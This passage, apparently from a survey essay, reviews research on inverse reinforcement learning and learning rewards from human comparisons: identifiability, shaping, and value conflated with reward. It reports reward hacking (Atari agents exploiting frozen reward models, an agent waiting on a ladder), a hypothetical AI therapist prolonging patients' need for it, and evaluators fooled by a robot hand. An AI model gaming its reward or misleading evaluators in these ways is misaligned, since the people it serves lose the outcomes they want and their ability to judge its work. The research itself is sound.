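They then ran two tests in which an agent learned a reward in one environment and they used that reward to train a new policy in another. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to go left around a wall during training and right at test time. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forwards, and the researchers then shrink and disable its two front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher scores are better.

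| What the new policy came from | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Earlier method scoring whole trajectories, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Earlier method, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Expert's policy copied directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. The rewards that depended on actions led the agent back along the old path, which the wall now blocked. The ant trained with the state-only reward learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, while ants trained with the alternatives did not move forwards at all. The state-only ant still scored only about 41% of what the true reward achieved, so the learned reward was useful but probably not close to the true one.

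Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance. In an imitation test with no change of environment, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted AIRL reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811.2. Perhaps the true reward in that task depends partly on actions.

Later methods transfer better. The method in *ConTraIRL* (2026) earned 93% to 97% of the expert's return on four simulated robots when tested on unseen combinations of dynamics and goals, while an earlier method, TraIRL, earned 50% to 57%. When only the dynamics changed, both earned 96% to 98%. But these scores measure how well the resulting policies perform, so a learned reward can score highly while being wrong about anything that makes no difference in the test environments.

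### How much the conditions exclude

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) shows for each condition that the ambiguity returns if we drop it.

The restriction to states is the most doubtful one for human ends. People seem to care about what they do and how things come about, as well as the states they end up in. A runner who wants to win without cheating cares how she reached the finishing line. Kang shows that if the reward can depend on actions, every potential-shaped version of the true reward fits the expert's behaviour equally well, and splitting the score into g and h doesn't help select the right one. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) nevertheless tries to learn a transferable reward that depends on actions. It ties the potential to empowerment, roughly a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next.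 But Fu and colleagues proved that when the true reward depends only on states, a learned reward that works under all dynamics must also depend only on states. In that case, an action-dependent reward can transfer to some dynamics at most.

We could try to satisfy the condition by adding information to the state, such as whether the runner has cheated, but this can break the third condition. In the bakery world, suppose we treat "home after a walk back" and "home after staying in" as separate states. We can then write a liking for the walk home, or a dislike of staying in, as a reward for a state. But "home after a walk back" can be reached only from the bakery, and the bakery leads only there, so this home state has no link to any other state. The third condition fails, and the old ambiguity returns. The same behaviour results from a reward of 1 for the bakery, 1.11 for home after a walk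 back, or −0.53 for home after staying in.

Researchers disagree about how often real problems meet the linking condition. *f-IRL* (2020), which proves a similar theorem for another algorithm, calls the condition mild and says that all of its test environments satisfy it. Kang argues, in effect, that deterministic systems with few choices or separate regions routinely fail it. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the condition is sometimes too weak, because some dynamics satisfy it but fail a stricter test on the matrix of transition probabilities, and the learned reward can then be wrong by more than a constant. Kang's proof covers deterministic dynamics in which every state has a predecessor, so these counterexamples presumably lie outside those cases.

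Random transitions cause two further problems. The true advantage of an action doesn't depend on which next state follows, but AIRL's score generally does, so the two may be impossible to match. Averaging h over the possible next states can fix this, but h remains ambiguous. Suppose one action leads to a state where the error in h is 0, while another leads with equal probability to a state where it is 1 or a state where it is −1. Both actions have an average error of 0, so we can't tell from the expert's choice between them that h is wrong.

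Kang prefers the usual solution among economists who study the same problem, which is to assume that the reward of one action, called the anchor, is already known in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the price of an engine is known. An anchor determines all the other rewards without requiring that they depend only on the state or that the dynamics be deterministic.

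In the bakery world, if we know that staying in and walking home are both worth 0, eating must be worth 1. If we instead assume that eating and walking home are worth 0, staying in must be worth −0.53. An anchor therefore identifies a person's ends only if it is true of that person. The price of an engine may be easy to find, but we would need evidence other than someone's choices to find out how they feel about an evening at home.

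### Learned rewards with errors that shaping cannot remove

Jenner and Gleave tested whether, in practice, the learner ends up with the true reward plus some shaping, as we have assumed so far.

The first experiments used hand-designed rewards in a 10 by 10 grid. The Goal reward gave 1 at a square in the top right corner and nothing elsewhere. The Path reward also favoured a particular diagonal route to the goal. Shaping disguised both rewards, using the distance to the goal, its negative, or random numbers as the potential. The rules recovered something close to the original reward in every case, even with random shaping, which made the rewards especially confusing to look at.

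This is good evidence that the rules can undo shaping when the underlying reward is simple. But in the Path result, they left the bonus for the diagonal route in the essential reward because it was not potential shaping. Like the bicycle bonus, it would then count as an end even if a designer had meant it only as guidance.

Jenner and Gleave then applied the same rules to rewards that algorithms had learned in the same two environments. One algorithm learned from comparisons between trajectories, with the comparisons generated from the true reward. Its rewards stayed very noisy after processing, though the goal was somewhat easier to see. The other, AIRL, learned rewards that were further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference. Jenner and Gleave conclude that neither algorithm had learned a complicated but validly shaped version of the true reward.

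Their AIRL experiment let the learned reward take a separate value for every step, so it did not test the best case. Even so, in theory the algorithms should learn the true reward plus shaping, given enough data and perfect training. They had too little data and imperfect training, and they made errors that the theory of shaping does not describe.

The researchers found a similar pattern in mountain car, a standard task in which a car must reach the top of a hill. They trained one reward on comparisons based on the true reward. They trained another on comparisons based on the true reward shaped with the optimal value function, to imitate people who already give credit for progress. Processing made both learned rewards simpler, and it helped more with the second, so it probably removed some of the shaping. Both were still noisy. When the researchers processed true rewards that they had shaped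 by hand, the results were simple and noise-free, which suggests that the remaining noise came from mistakes in learning.

Some mistakes are systematic. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block that appears in one of two corners. The network learned directly from the true rewards on an expert agent's steps, which made the task easy. The researchers measured which pixels affected the output and found that the network barely used the image from before the step, which it would need to locate the goal. They suspected that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the step and 1 if none is.

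In training the two rules agree, because the only way to hide the block is to stand on it. The researchers then made images on which the rules would disagree. When they removed the block, the network predicted a reward of about 1, although the agent had achieved nothing. When they added a second block and put the agent on the first, the network predicted about 0. With many blocks, the prediction was well below zero.

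Removing potential shaping would not help here. The learned reward closely matches the true one on the steps that occur in training, so there is hardly any shaping to remove, and the differences are in steps that never occurred. If we treated the non-shaping part of this reward as a list of ends, the absence of visible goals would be one of them.

Policies trained on the faulty learned reward still did about as well as those trained on the true one, even in a new world with two goal blocks. But Michaud and colleagues point out that if the world contained an object that destroyed all the goal blocks, the learned reward would send the agent to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward.

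In the video game Seaquest, a learned reward also relied mostly on an accidental feature, the score display. In the game Breakout, the displayed score changes one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward followed the ball instead. Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. Policies trained on the true reward scored 934 and 1,746. Good behaviour in a few environments is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward contains the right ends.

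### Watching the same person in several environments

If one environment leaves a reward ambiguous, we can watch the same person in another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this helps. Like Fu and colleagues, they assume an expert who chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always.

They first proved that in a single environment, for any value function we choose, exactly one reward is consistent with both that value function and the observed behaviour. An environment with n states therefore leaves n numbers undetermined. The bakery world has two states, and we could indeed set two of its three rewards to any values.

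They then proved that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The bakery shows how this works for discount factors. Going to the bakery and back is worth x + γy − (1 + γ)z more than staying in for the same two steps, where x, y and z are the rewards for eating, returning and staying. When γ is 0.9, this comes to 1 for the bread lover, for the person who gets 1.11 from walking home and for the person who gets −0.53 from staying in. Now suppose all three become less patient, so that γ falls to 0.5.

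| What the person cares about | Trip's advantage, γ = 0.9 | Trip's advantage, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eating bread | 1 | 1 |
| Walking home | 1 | 0.56 |
| Not staying in | 1 | 0.79 |

Bread comes at once, so impatience does not reduce its appeal. The pleasure of the walk home comes a step later and is discounted by nearly half. All three people still prefer to go out, so perfect planners would continue to behave alike. But people who make more mistakes when less is at stake would now stay in at different rates, and we could infer from those rates that the first person's reward is (1, 0, 0) plus some constant.

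Adding more environments never reveals the constant, so we can't tell whether the person likes bread and is neutral about everything else, or is neutral about bread and dislikes everything else. Cao and colleagues note that only observing the person's reward or value directly could settle this.

Changing the dynamics works for a similar reason. If the reward is a function of the state and action, shaping depends on where the action leads, so the same potential usually produces different rewards in different environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same alternative reward, which then fits the behaviour in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in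 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for this. The unknowns are the two value functions, which contain 2n numbers for n states, and the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from the two environments has rank 2n − 1.

A deadline can replace a second environment. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied experts with a limited number of steps and a reward that does not change over time, and Cao and colleagues extended their result to environments that involve chance. On the last step, the person has no future to plan for, so their choice depends only on immediate rewards. In the bakery world, for a person at home with one step left, going out has an advantage of 1 if they love bread and 0.53 if they hate staying in. If they only enjoy the walk home, they gain nothing by going out, because they will have no time to walk back. Choices made with two steps left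 supply the remaining information, and the reward is again determined up to a constant. This works only if the person knows about the deadline and plans for it, and the learner knows what, if anything, the person gets at the end.

All of these results depend on knowing how patient people are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested what happens when the learner does not know this. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With the full set of experts in each problem, only the correct discount factors fitted the experts' behaviour.

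People may not have a fixed discount factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the earlier identification results, including those of Cao and colleagues, assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Some algorithms allow for hyperbolic discounting, in which the first delays matter most, but their designers did not establish how much of the reward these algorithms can recover.

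Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner who can set the environment's dynamics freely can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, using only a logarithmic number of experiments. They also showed that a simple greedy strategy for choosing environments is close to the best possible in the more realistic case where the learner must choose from a fixed list.

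*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) added guarantees about how well the learned reward transfers. The learner first observes the expert in each available environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment expected to give the most information about the most uncertain parts of the reward. After n rounds, the worst loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

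These guarantees assume that the expert plans optimally, apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows. The possible error grows in proportion to how far the expert's planning falls short of this. If the expert were a person, the features would be the possible ends that person might have, so someone would have to include bread as a feature before the learner could discover that the person likes it.

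The list of environments matters just as much. Nobody can rearrange a person's life at will, so a learner would have to rely on changes that happen anyway, such as house moves, shop closures and deadlines. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to environments outside the list, but only up to an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. For example, we could not learn from behaviour alone how the bread lover feels about parks if we only watched them in environments without a park, however long we watched.

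## Means learned as ends from human choices

A learner can show a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which is better, instead of inferring a reward from what the person does. This lets people judge behaviour they could not produce themselves, such as a robot's backflip. But people tend to favour a clip that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, while the standard method assumes they are comparing the rewards the agent has already received in each clip. The learner can therefore mistake a means for an end, and removing shaping does not correct the mistake.

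### Two models of a choice

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this approach practical for large neural networks. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks one, calls a tie or declines to compare them. A network r̂ estimates the reward of every step. If R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the sums of these estimates over the two clips, the method assumes that

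P(person picks clip 1) = exp R̂₁ / (exp R̂₁ + exp R̂₂) = σ(R̂₁ − R̂₂).

Here σ(x) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the sums are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if the first is larger by 3, it is about 0.95. Training adjusts r̂ until it predicts the person's choices as well as possible. Meanwhile, an agent learns to maximise r̂, and its behaviour supplies new clips.

The method works well in many tasks. Simulated robots trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

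A clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards within it. The formula assumes that people choose between clips by partial return alone. The contractors who compared the clips were told to do roughly that, by judging only the events they saw in the clip and ignoring how the agent had got into its situation.

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward only when it reaches its goal. In one clip the robot moves towards the goal and in another it moves away, but it doesn't arrive in either. Both partial returns are zero, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to pick either clip, although most would probably pick the first.

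Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people also count what they expect to happen next. If V(end) is the return a person expects after the last state of a clip, then

P(person picks clip 1) = σ([R₁ + V(end₁)] − [R₂ + V(end₂)]),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the person's true rewards. The quantity in each pair of square brackets is the bootstrapped return. A chess player who cares only about winning might prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because V is higher after the capture. A learner that assumes partial return would conclude that the player values capturing queens.

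### How value becomes reward

The error is easiest to see when each clip shows a single transition. Suppose both clips start in state s, and the first ends in p and the second in q. A person who chooses by bootstrapped return compares r(s) + V(p) with r(s) + V(q). The reward for s cancels, so the probability of picking the first clip is σ(V(p) − V(q)).

For the same two clips, the learner adds up its estimated rewards for the states in each. The estimate for s cancels here too, so the learner predicts a probability of σ(r̂(p) − r̂(q)). This prediction is exactly right if r̂(p) − r̂(q) equals V(p) − V(q).

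Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy proved the general result in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. If the learned reward depends only on states, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data, the learned reward fits the person's choices perfectly but equals the value function, up to a constant, rather than the person's reward.

With longer clips, the learned reward is a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates the two if

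c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the learned reward, which does not affect the ranking of policies in their setting. The number β is the degree of conflation, and it equals 1 when the clips are single transitions.

### A trap with three states

Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example showing that even a little conflation can do substantial harm, even though it rewards the agent for being in states that people consider promising.

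An agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 0.01 probability of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. There it can wait or move on to the goal, where the reward is 20. From the goal it always returns to the common state. The agent should maximise its average reward per step over the long run, with no discounting.

The best policy is always to move on. A full round takes an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal, and gives a total reward of −1 + 20 = 19. The average reward is 19/102, or about 0.19 per step.

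Now suppose the agent learns from a proxy reward that gives 1 at the intermediate state, where the true reward gives −1. Waiting there gives a proxy reward of 1 per step, while a full round averages (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 per step. The agent therefore stays at the intermediate state forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can produce.

A proxy reward smaller than 1 can also trap the agent. We can calculate from a condition in the proofs of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that any proxy reward above about 0.198 is enough, even though the reward for the goal is still 20.

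The table shows how such a proxy can arise, with values given relative to the common state. Being in the intermediate state saves the agent an average of 100 steps of waiting. Each step is worth an average of 0.186 under the best policy, so the intermediate state has a value of 18.63.

| State | True reward | Value | Nine parts reward, one part value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
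| Goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

The last column, where β is 0.1, is almost the same as the proxy with a reward of 1. A β slightly over 0.06 is enough to trap the agent. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, traps the agent if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. If the learner compares single transitions, so that β is 1, and the chance of leaving is 0.01, the trap occurs whenever the goal's reward exceeds about 1.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if its reward exceeds 1, so nearly every goal worth pursuing produces the trap.

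Longer clips can help. Suppose the person compares ten states of waiting at the intermediate state with ten states of waiting in the common state. The first clip's bootstrapped return is nine rewards of −1 plus a value of 18.63, or 9.63, and the second's is 0. A learner that spreads the difference over ten states gives the intermediate state a reward 0.96 higher than the common state's. With 25 states per clip, the difference per state is −0.21, so the intermediate state no longer has the higher learned reward. But if the goal's reward is 100, the value of the intermediate state rises to about 97, and even clips of 25 states give it a learned reward of 2.9. If the learner gets the other two rewards right, the agent is trapped again.

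Whether the agent gets stuck also depends on its discount factor. Under the proxy that gives a reward of 1 per step for waiting, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets a return of 10 from waiting forever and about 20 from moving on, so it moves on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 100 and about 41, so it waits forever. The agents that get stuck are the ones that plan far ahead, which are also the ones we would want for distant goals.

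Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to two features of the environment: the agent can't visit the high-reward state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a state with high value but low reward. They suggest that an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might face such an environment. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward function learned from transcripts of good therapy would probably assign reward to short periods of resistance. Since a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the AI could get more reward by asking for short periods again and again. This example is hypothetical, and the theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state environment.

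### Paying for value and paying for progress

The proxy resembles shaping because it rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal. But it adds the value of a state to the reward on every visit, whereas potential shaping with V as the potential adds only the change in value. The next table adds that change, undiscounted, to the true reward, which is assigned to the state the agent is leaving.

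| Step | True reward | True reward plus change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Common to intermediate | 0 | 18.63 |
| Wait at the intermediate state | −1 | −1 |
| Intermediate to goal | −1 | 0.19 |
| Goal to common | 20 | 0.19 |

Reaching the intermediate state now earns 18.63, far more than the proxy gives, but the agent must go round again to collect this reward a second time. Waiting there still earns −1, and a full round still earns 19. Because the shaping rewards telescope, their sum always stays between −19.81 and 19.81, so they don't affect the long-run average.

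No rule for removing shaping can turn the proxy into the true reward. A waiting step begins and ends in the same state, so without discounting its shaping reward is zero for every potential. Waiting at the intermediate state earns 1 less than waiting in the common state under the true reward, but 1 more under the proxy. Shaping or adding a constant to every reward leaves the difference between the two waiting rewards unchanged, and multiplying every reward by a positive number preserves its sign.

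The same conclusion follows from the 1999 theorem, because the proxy makes it best to stay at the intermediate state, while the true reward makes it best to leave. With discounting, a potential can change the reward for waiting, but the theorem still applies to any agent patient enough to do best under the proxy by staying.

Like the bicycle bonus, the learned reward for a means would therefore remain in the non-shaping part and count as an end. But in Jenner and Gleave's mountain-car test, the simulated people rewarded changes in value, which is the harmless form of shaping.

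### What people's judgments express

So we need to know whether people judge a clip by where it ends or by how much progress it shows. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares three models of preference for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which are partial return, change in expected return, and regret. The change in expected return is the partial return plus the value of the last state minus the value of the first. Regret adds up how much worse each action in the clip was than the best one available.

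Knox and colleagues illustrate regret with two clips that both have a partial return of −2. One has a regret of 4 and the other has less, because it shows better decisions. They expect readers to prefer the second clip, as the regret model predicts, while the partial return model treats the two as equal.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and several of the same colleagues found that regret predicted real people's preferences better than partial return did, and led to better learned rewards. They also found that changes in state value carried information about these preferences that partial return missed. This is good evidence against the standard assumption but weaker evidence for bootstrapped return, because regret and the change in expected return both take account of where a clip begins, which bootstrapped return ignores.

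How much harm the standard method does depends on which of these models describes human choices. If people choose by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it learns the optimal advantage function, which has the same optimal policies as the true reward. If people choose by bootstrapped return, it can learn the value function as the reward and so treat means as ends.

Even the optimal advantage function is safe only if it is learned accurately. Marklund and colleagues report that, in experiments by Knox and colleagues, agents whose learned reward only approximated this function did poorly on tasks that end. One possible reason is that comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. In a task that ends, even a small positive constant rewards the agent for putting off finishing.

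People who give direct praise and criticism also seem to look beyond immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2015 study, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, in which Ho and colleagues found that people's feedback often indicated how good an action was compared with the best one. A learner that treated this feedback as reward could be encouraged to stay in states with no true reward. This makes sense if people use praise to mean "good choice". For example, a dog trainer may praise every step towards the slippers without intending the dog to collect praise by walking back and forth.

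Experiments with video games show similar behaviour, even though contractors were told to judge only what they saw. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. This helped because an agent exploring at random rarely passes one. The agent trained on human comparisons outperformed one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

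A later study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), had worse results. In Pong and Breakout, people prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent sometimes let the ball past because it could then get an easy hit when play restarted. It thus pursued hitting the ball, which is a means to winning, at the expense of winning.

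In other cases people preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues hoped these preferences would encourage exploration, but they created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. They also found that human feedback beat labels generated from the game score in only one of the nine games, Beamrider, probably because people had shaped the reward there.

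Some of the remaining shortfall came from labelling errors rather than from confusing means with ends. People mislabelled 5% to 10% of the comparisons, which especially hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. They also penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Their choices alone don't show whether they wanted to avoid death as a means to a high score or for its own sake.

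### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known example of the trap also comes from Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful training runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found ways to raise the learned reward while their true scores collapsed.

Marklund and colleagues describe a video of one of these agents playing Montezuma's Revenge. To complete the level, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, but the agent climbs to the top rung and stays there. The learned reward is high while it climbs, which suggests that the reward model rewards getting closer to the key. As in the three-state example, the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely but can't complete the level over and over. In Private Eye, a similar agent moves left and right below a window where a suspect is hiding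 and collects learned reward without catching him.

It is less clear that human foresight caused this. Van Roy's lecture notes attribute the ladder to human choices, but the frozen reward models in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments apparently learned from synthetic labels. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per game with human labels for that kind of analysis. A program produced the synthetic labels by comparing the game scores in each pair of clips, without accounting for what might happen later.

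Ibarz and colleagues offer another explanation. Their reward models matched the true score well over long stretches of play but less well over short ones, so an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. If a network learns that clips containing the key are good, it may reward everything in those clips, including the ladder. In some runs, they also automatically labelled clips of an expert player as better than the agent's early clips, which could have taught the model to reward whatever the expert did on the way to the key.

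The same caution applies to a result from Christiano and colleagues, whose simulated robots did slightly better after 1,400 synthetic comparisons than robots trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before high rewards. Marklund and Van Roy cite this part of the study as a sign that people's choices depend on anticipated rewards. But the labels came from the true reward, so any anticipation must have come from the network. Means may therefore be learned as ends in two ways, through people's foresight and through the network's imprecision, and correcting for foresight would prevent only the first.

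Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. If labelling continued during training, new comparisons could mark the useless behaviour as bad. This works when labels are based on the score, since waiting on a ladder scores nothing. But a person who judges clips by where they end might still prefer the top of the ladder to the bottom. The theorem for single transitions holds for any set of comparisons that links all the states, so more comparisons of the same kind would not help.

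### Learning reward and value together

Marklund and Van Roy remedy this by having the learner estimate V as well as r. The learner fits both to the person's choices using the formula for bootstrapped return, so it can attribute a preference for a promising ending to V without increasing r.

The three-state example shows how this separates the two. Suppose two clips end in the intermediate state, one with the agent arriving from the common state and one with the agent already waiting there. The endings have the same value, so the person's choice depends only on the rewards for the starting states, which are 0 and −1. If two clips instead end in the common state, one starting at the goal and one starting in the common state, the value cancels again and the starting rewards differ by 20. The learner can recover the true rewards of 0, −1 and 20, up to a constant, from how often the person picks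 each clip, using only single transitions.

Marklund and Van Roy's theorem generalises this result. It rests on two axioms:

- Some reward function expresses the person's preferences between possible futures. A future with a higher average reward is better, and if two averages are equal, the future with the higher total in the limit is better.
- The person imagines some policy and some dynamics that continue every clip. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the future that begins with the first clip and continues in the imagined way. In the imagined continuation, where a clip ends has no effect on how often each state occurs in the long run.

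It follows that some pair (r, V) reproduces the person's preferences between clips, and that in any such pair, r expresses the person's preferences between whole futures. This holds even if the imagined policy and dynamics are completely wrong, because the person's mistaken beliefs affect V but change r by at most a constant.

This result is stronger than what we usually get from behaviour, because the futures in the theorem can contain any sequence of states, including sequences the environment does not allow. Preferences over all of these futures determine the reward up to scale and a constant, which removes the ambiguity that potential shaping normally leaves.

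Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knew the walls were solid. The other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. Their choices between clips differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both.

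Reducing the typical error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the lowest reward to 1 for the highest, took about 15,000 comparisons, which is a lot for 25 squares. One person would need 20 hours to make them at the rate of 750 an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume. Their own experiments used at most 6,800 human or synthetic comparisons per game. But the grid experiment estimated each square separately, and a network that generalised between similar states might need fewer.

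The experiment was deliberately hard, because it left out pairs of clips that ended in the same square. Learning was faster when all clips ended in the same place, since the values then cancelled. Multiplying the value function by 2, 4 or 8 made learning much slower. The slowdown is worrying because values are large compared with rewards in the environments where conflation does the most harm.

### What the remedy assumes about people

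Both people in the grid experiment were simulated, and their choices followed the bootstrapped return formula except for random errors of the kind the learner expected. The experiment therefore shows that the method can undo conflation if real people choose this way, but it doesn't test whether they do.

Marklund and Van Roy show that if people instead judge clips by regret, and have correct beliefs about the environment, the method still learns a reward with the right optimal policies. But this reward is an advantage function, and the learned V is zero everywhere. In the three-state example, the best action in each state would get 0, waiting in the intermediate state would get −1.19, and waiting in the common state would get −0.19. As in the bakery, only penalties remain, so the method can no longer separate ends from means. The 2022 study suggests that regret describes real people better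 than the standard model does.

If people judge by regret and have false beliefs, none of the learning methods that Marklund and Van Roy compare reliably recovers a suitable reward. In their example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around may prefer a clip in which the robot heads for the left edge. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that something on the left is valuable.

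The method also assumes that people's rewards depend on states the learner can observe, and that each person's beliefs about how the world works stay fixed. Marklund and Van Roy note that watching a clip might change those beliefs. For example, someone who sees the robot bump into a wall could learn that the grid does not wrap around, and then value its corners differently.

Even a good correction might leave some instrumental value in the learned reward. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and in the three-state example a remainder of just over 6% is enough to trap the agent. In December 2025, Van Roy's lecture notes still listed the conflation of means and ends as an open challenge in reward learning.

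Another option is to change how people answer. The 2022 study suggested using the interface to encourage people to follow a chosen preference model, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* takes up that idea. If people could learn to count only the rewards inside a clip, the standard method would recover their ends. However, the contractors in the video-game experiments already had similar instructions, and some still rewarded progress.

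People can also be wrong about what a clip shows. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it seemed to be holding it. Lang and Forré propose to model what evaluators believe happened and apply their feedback to that event instead of the real one. Their work is theoretical, and the method can recover a person's values only if its model of the person's beliefs is accurate or at least flexible enough to include the truth. Marklund and Van Roy's V represents beliefs about what follows a clip, so a learner might need to account for both kinds of belief to find out what someone wanted from the robot hand.

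## Habits read as values

The people in the examples so far sometimes make mistakes or hold false beliefs, but they always choose an action because of what they expect to gain. Some actions may have no such explanation. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe a professor who takes his usual path across campus, finds it blocked and turns towards an open doorway. On their account, the familiar surroundings triggered the usual route, and he began to pursue a goal consciously only when he reached the barrier. Most modern accounts define a habit as a response that a situation triggers directly because the person has often repeated it there. Wood and colleagues note that some researchers instead think specific goals drive all human actions.

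If habits do work like this, a learner that assumes every action serves an end will credit people with ends they don't have.

### Repetition without value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig built a model of such habits in *Habits without values* (2019). In their model, taking an action in a situation makes the person more likely to take it there again, however it turns out. In the simplest version of this idea, each action has a habit strength H, which changes after every choice:

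H ← H + α(c − H).

Here c is 1 if the person took the action and 0 if not, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The formula contains no reward. If α is 0.1 and someone stays at home 30 mornings in a row, the strength of that habit rises from 0 to 0.96, whether or not they enjoyed those mornings.

A second, goal-directed system estimates the value of each action, and behaviour depends on a weighted mix of this system and the habit system. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate an agent with two actions. For 1,000 trials, action A is rewarded half the time and action B is never rewarded, and then the odds are reversed. The goal-directed system soon favours B, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. Because the habit system learns from every action, including those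 the goal-directed system selects, a deliberate choice can become a habit that persists after the reason for the choice is gone.

*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a rival account, in which a habit depends on a stored estimate of how rewarding an action has been in a given context. The difference matters to anyone trying to infer values from habits. If habits store such estimates, a bread lover will get into the habit of staying in only if staying in has been rewarding. Otherwise, being kept in for a few weeks by illness or snow could be enough to form the habit.

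Some evidence points to a value-free process in the brain. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In one brain region, the dopamine signal during a movement shrank as the movement became a more predictable response to the sound. It grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound, but did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Stimulating dopamine release there made the mice more likely to repeat the action they had just taken. However, the researchers' modelling indicated that this signal could support reward-guided learning only alongside a second signal that tracks reward.

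The evidence in people is less direct. If habits were stored values, people who learn mainly from past payoffs should be the most prone to them. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* found no separate link between this kind of learning and habits. People who learned using a model of what leads to what were less prone to habits, as both accounts predict.

### A bread lover who stays in

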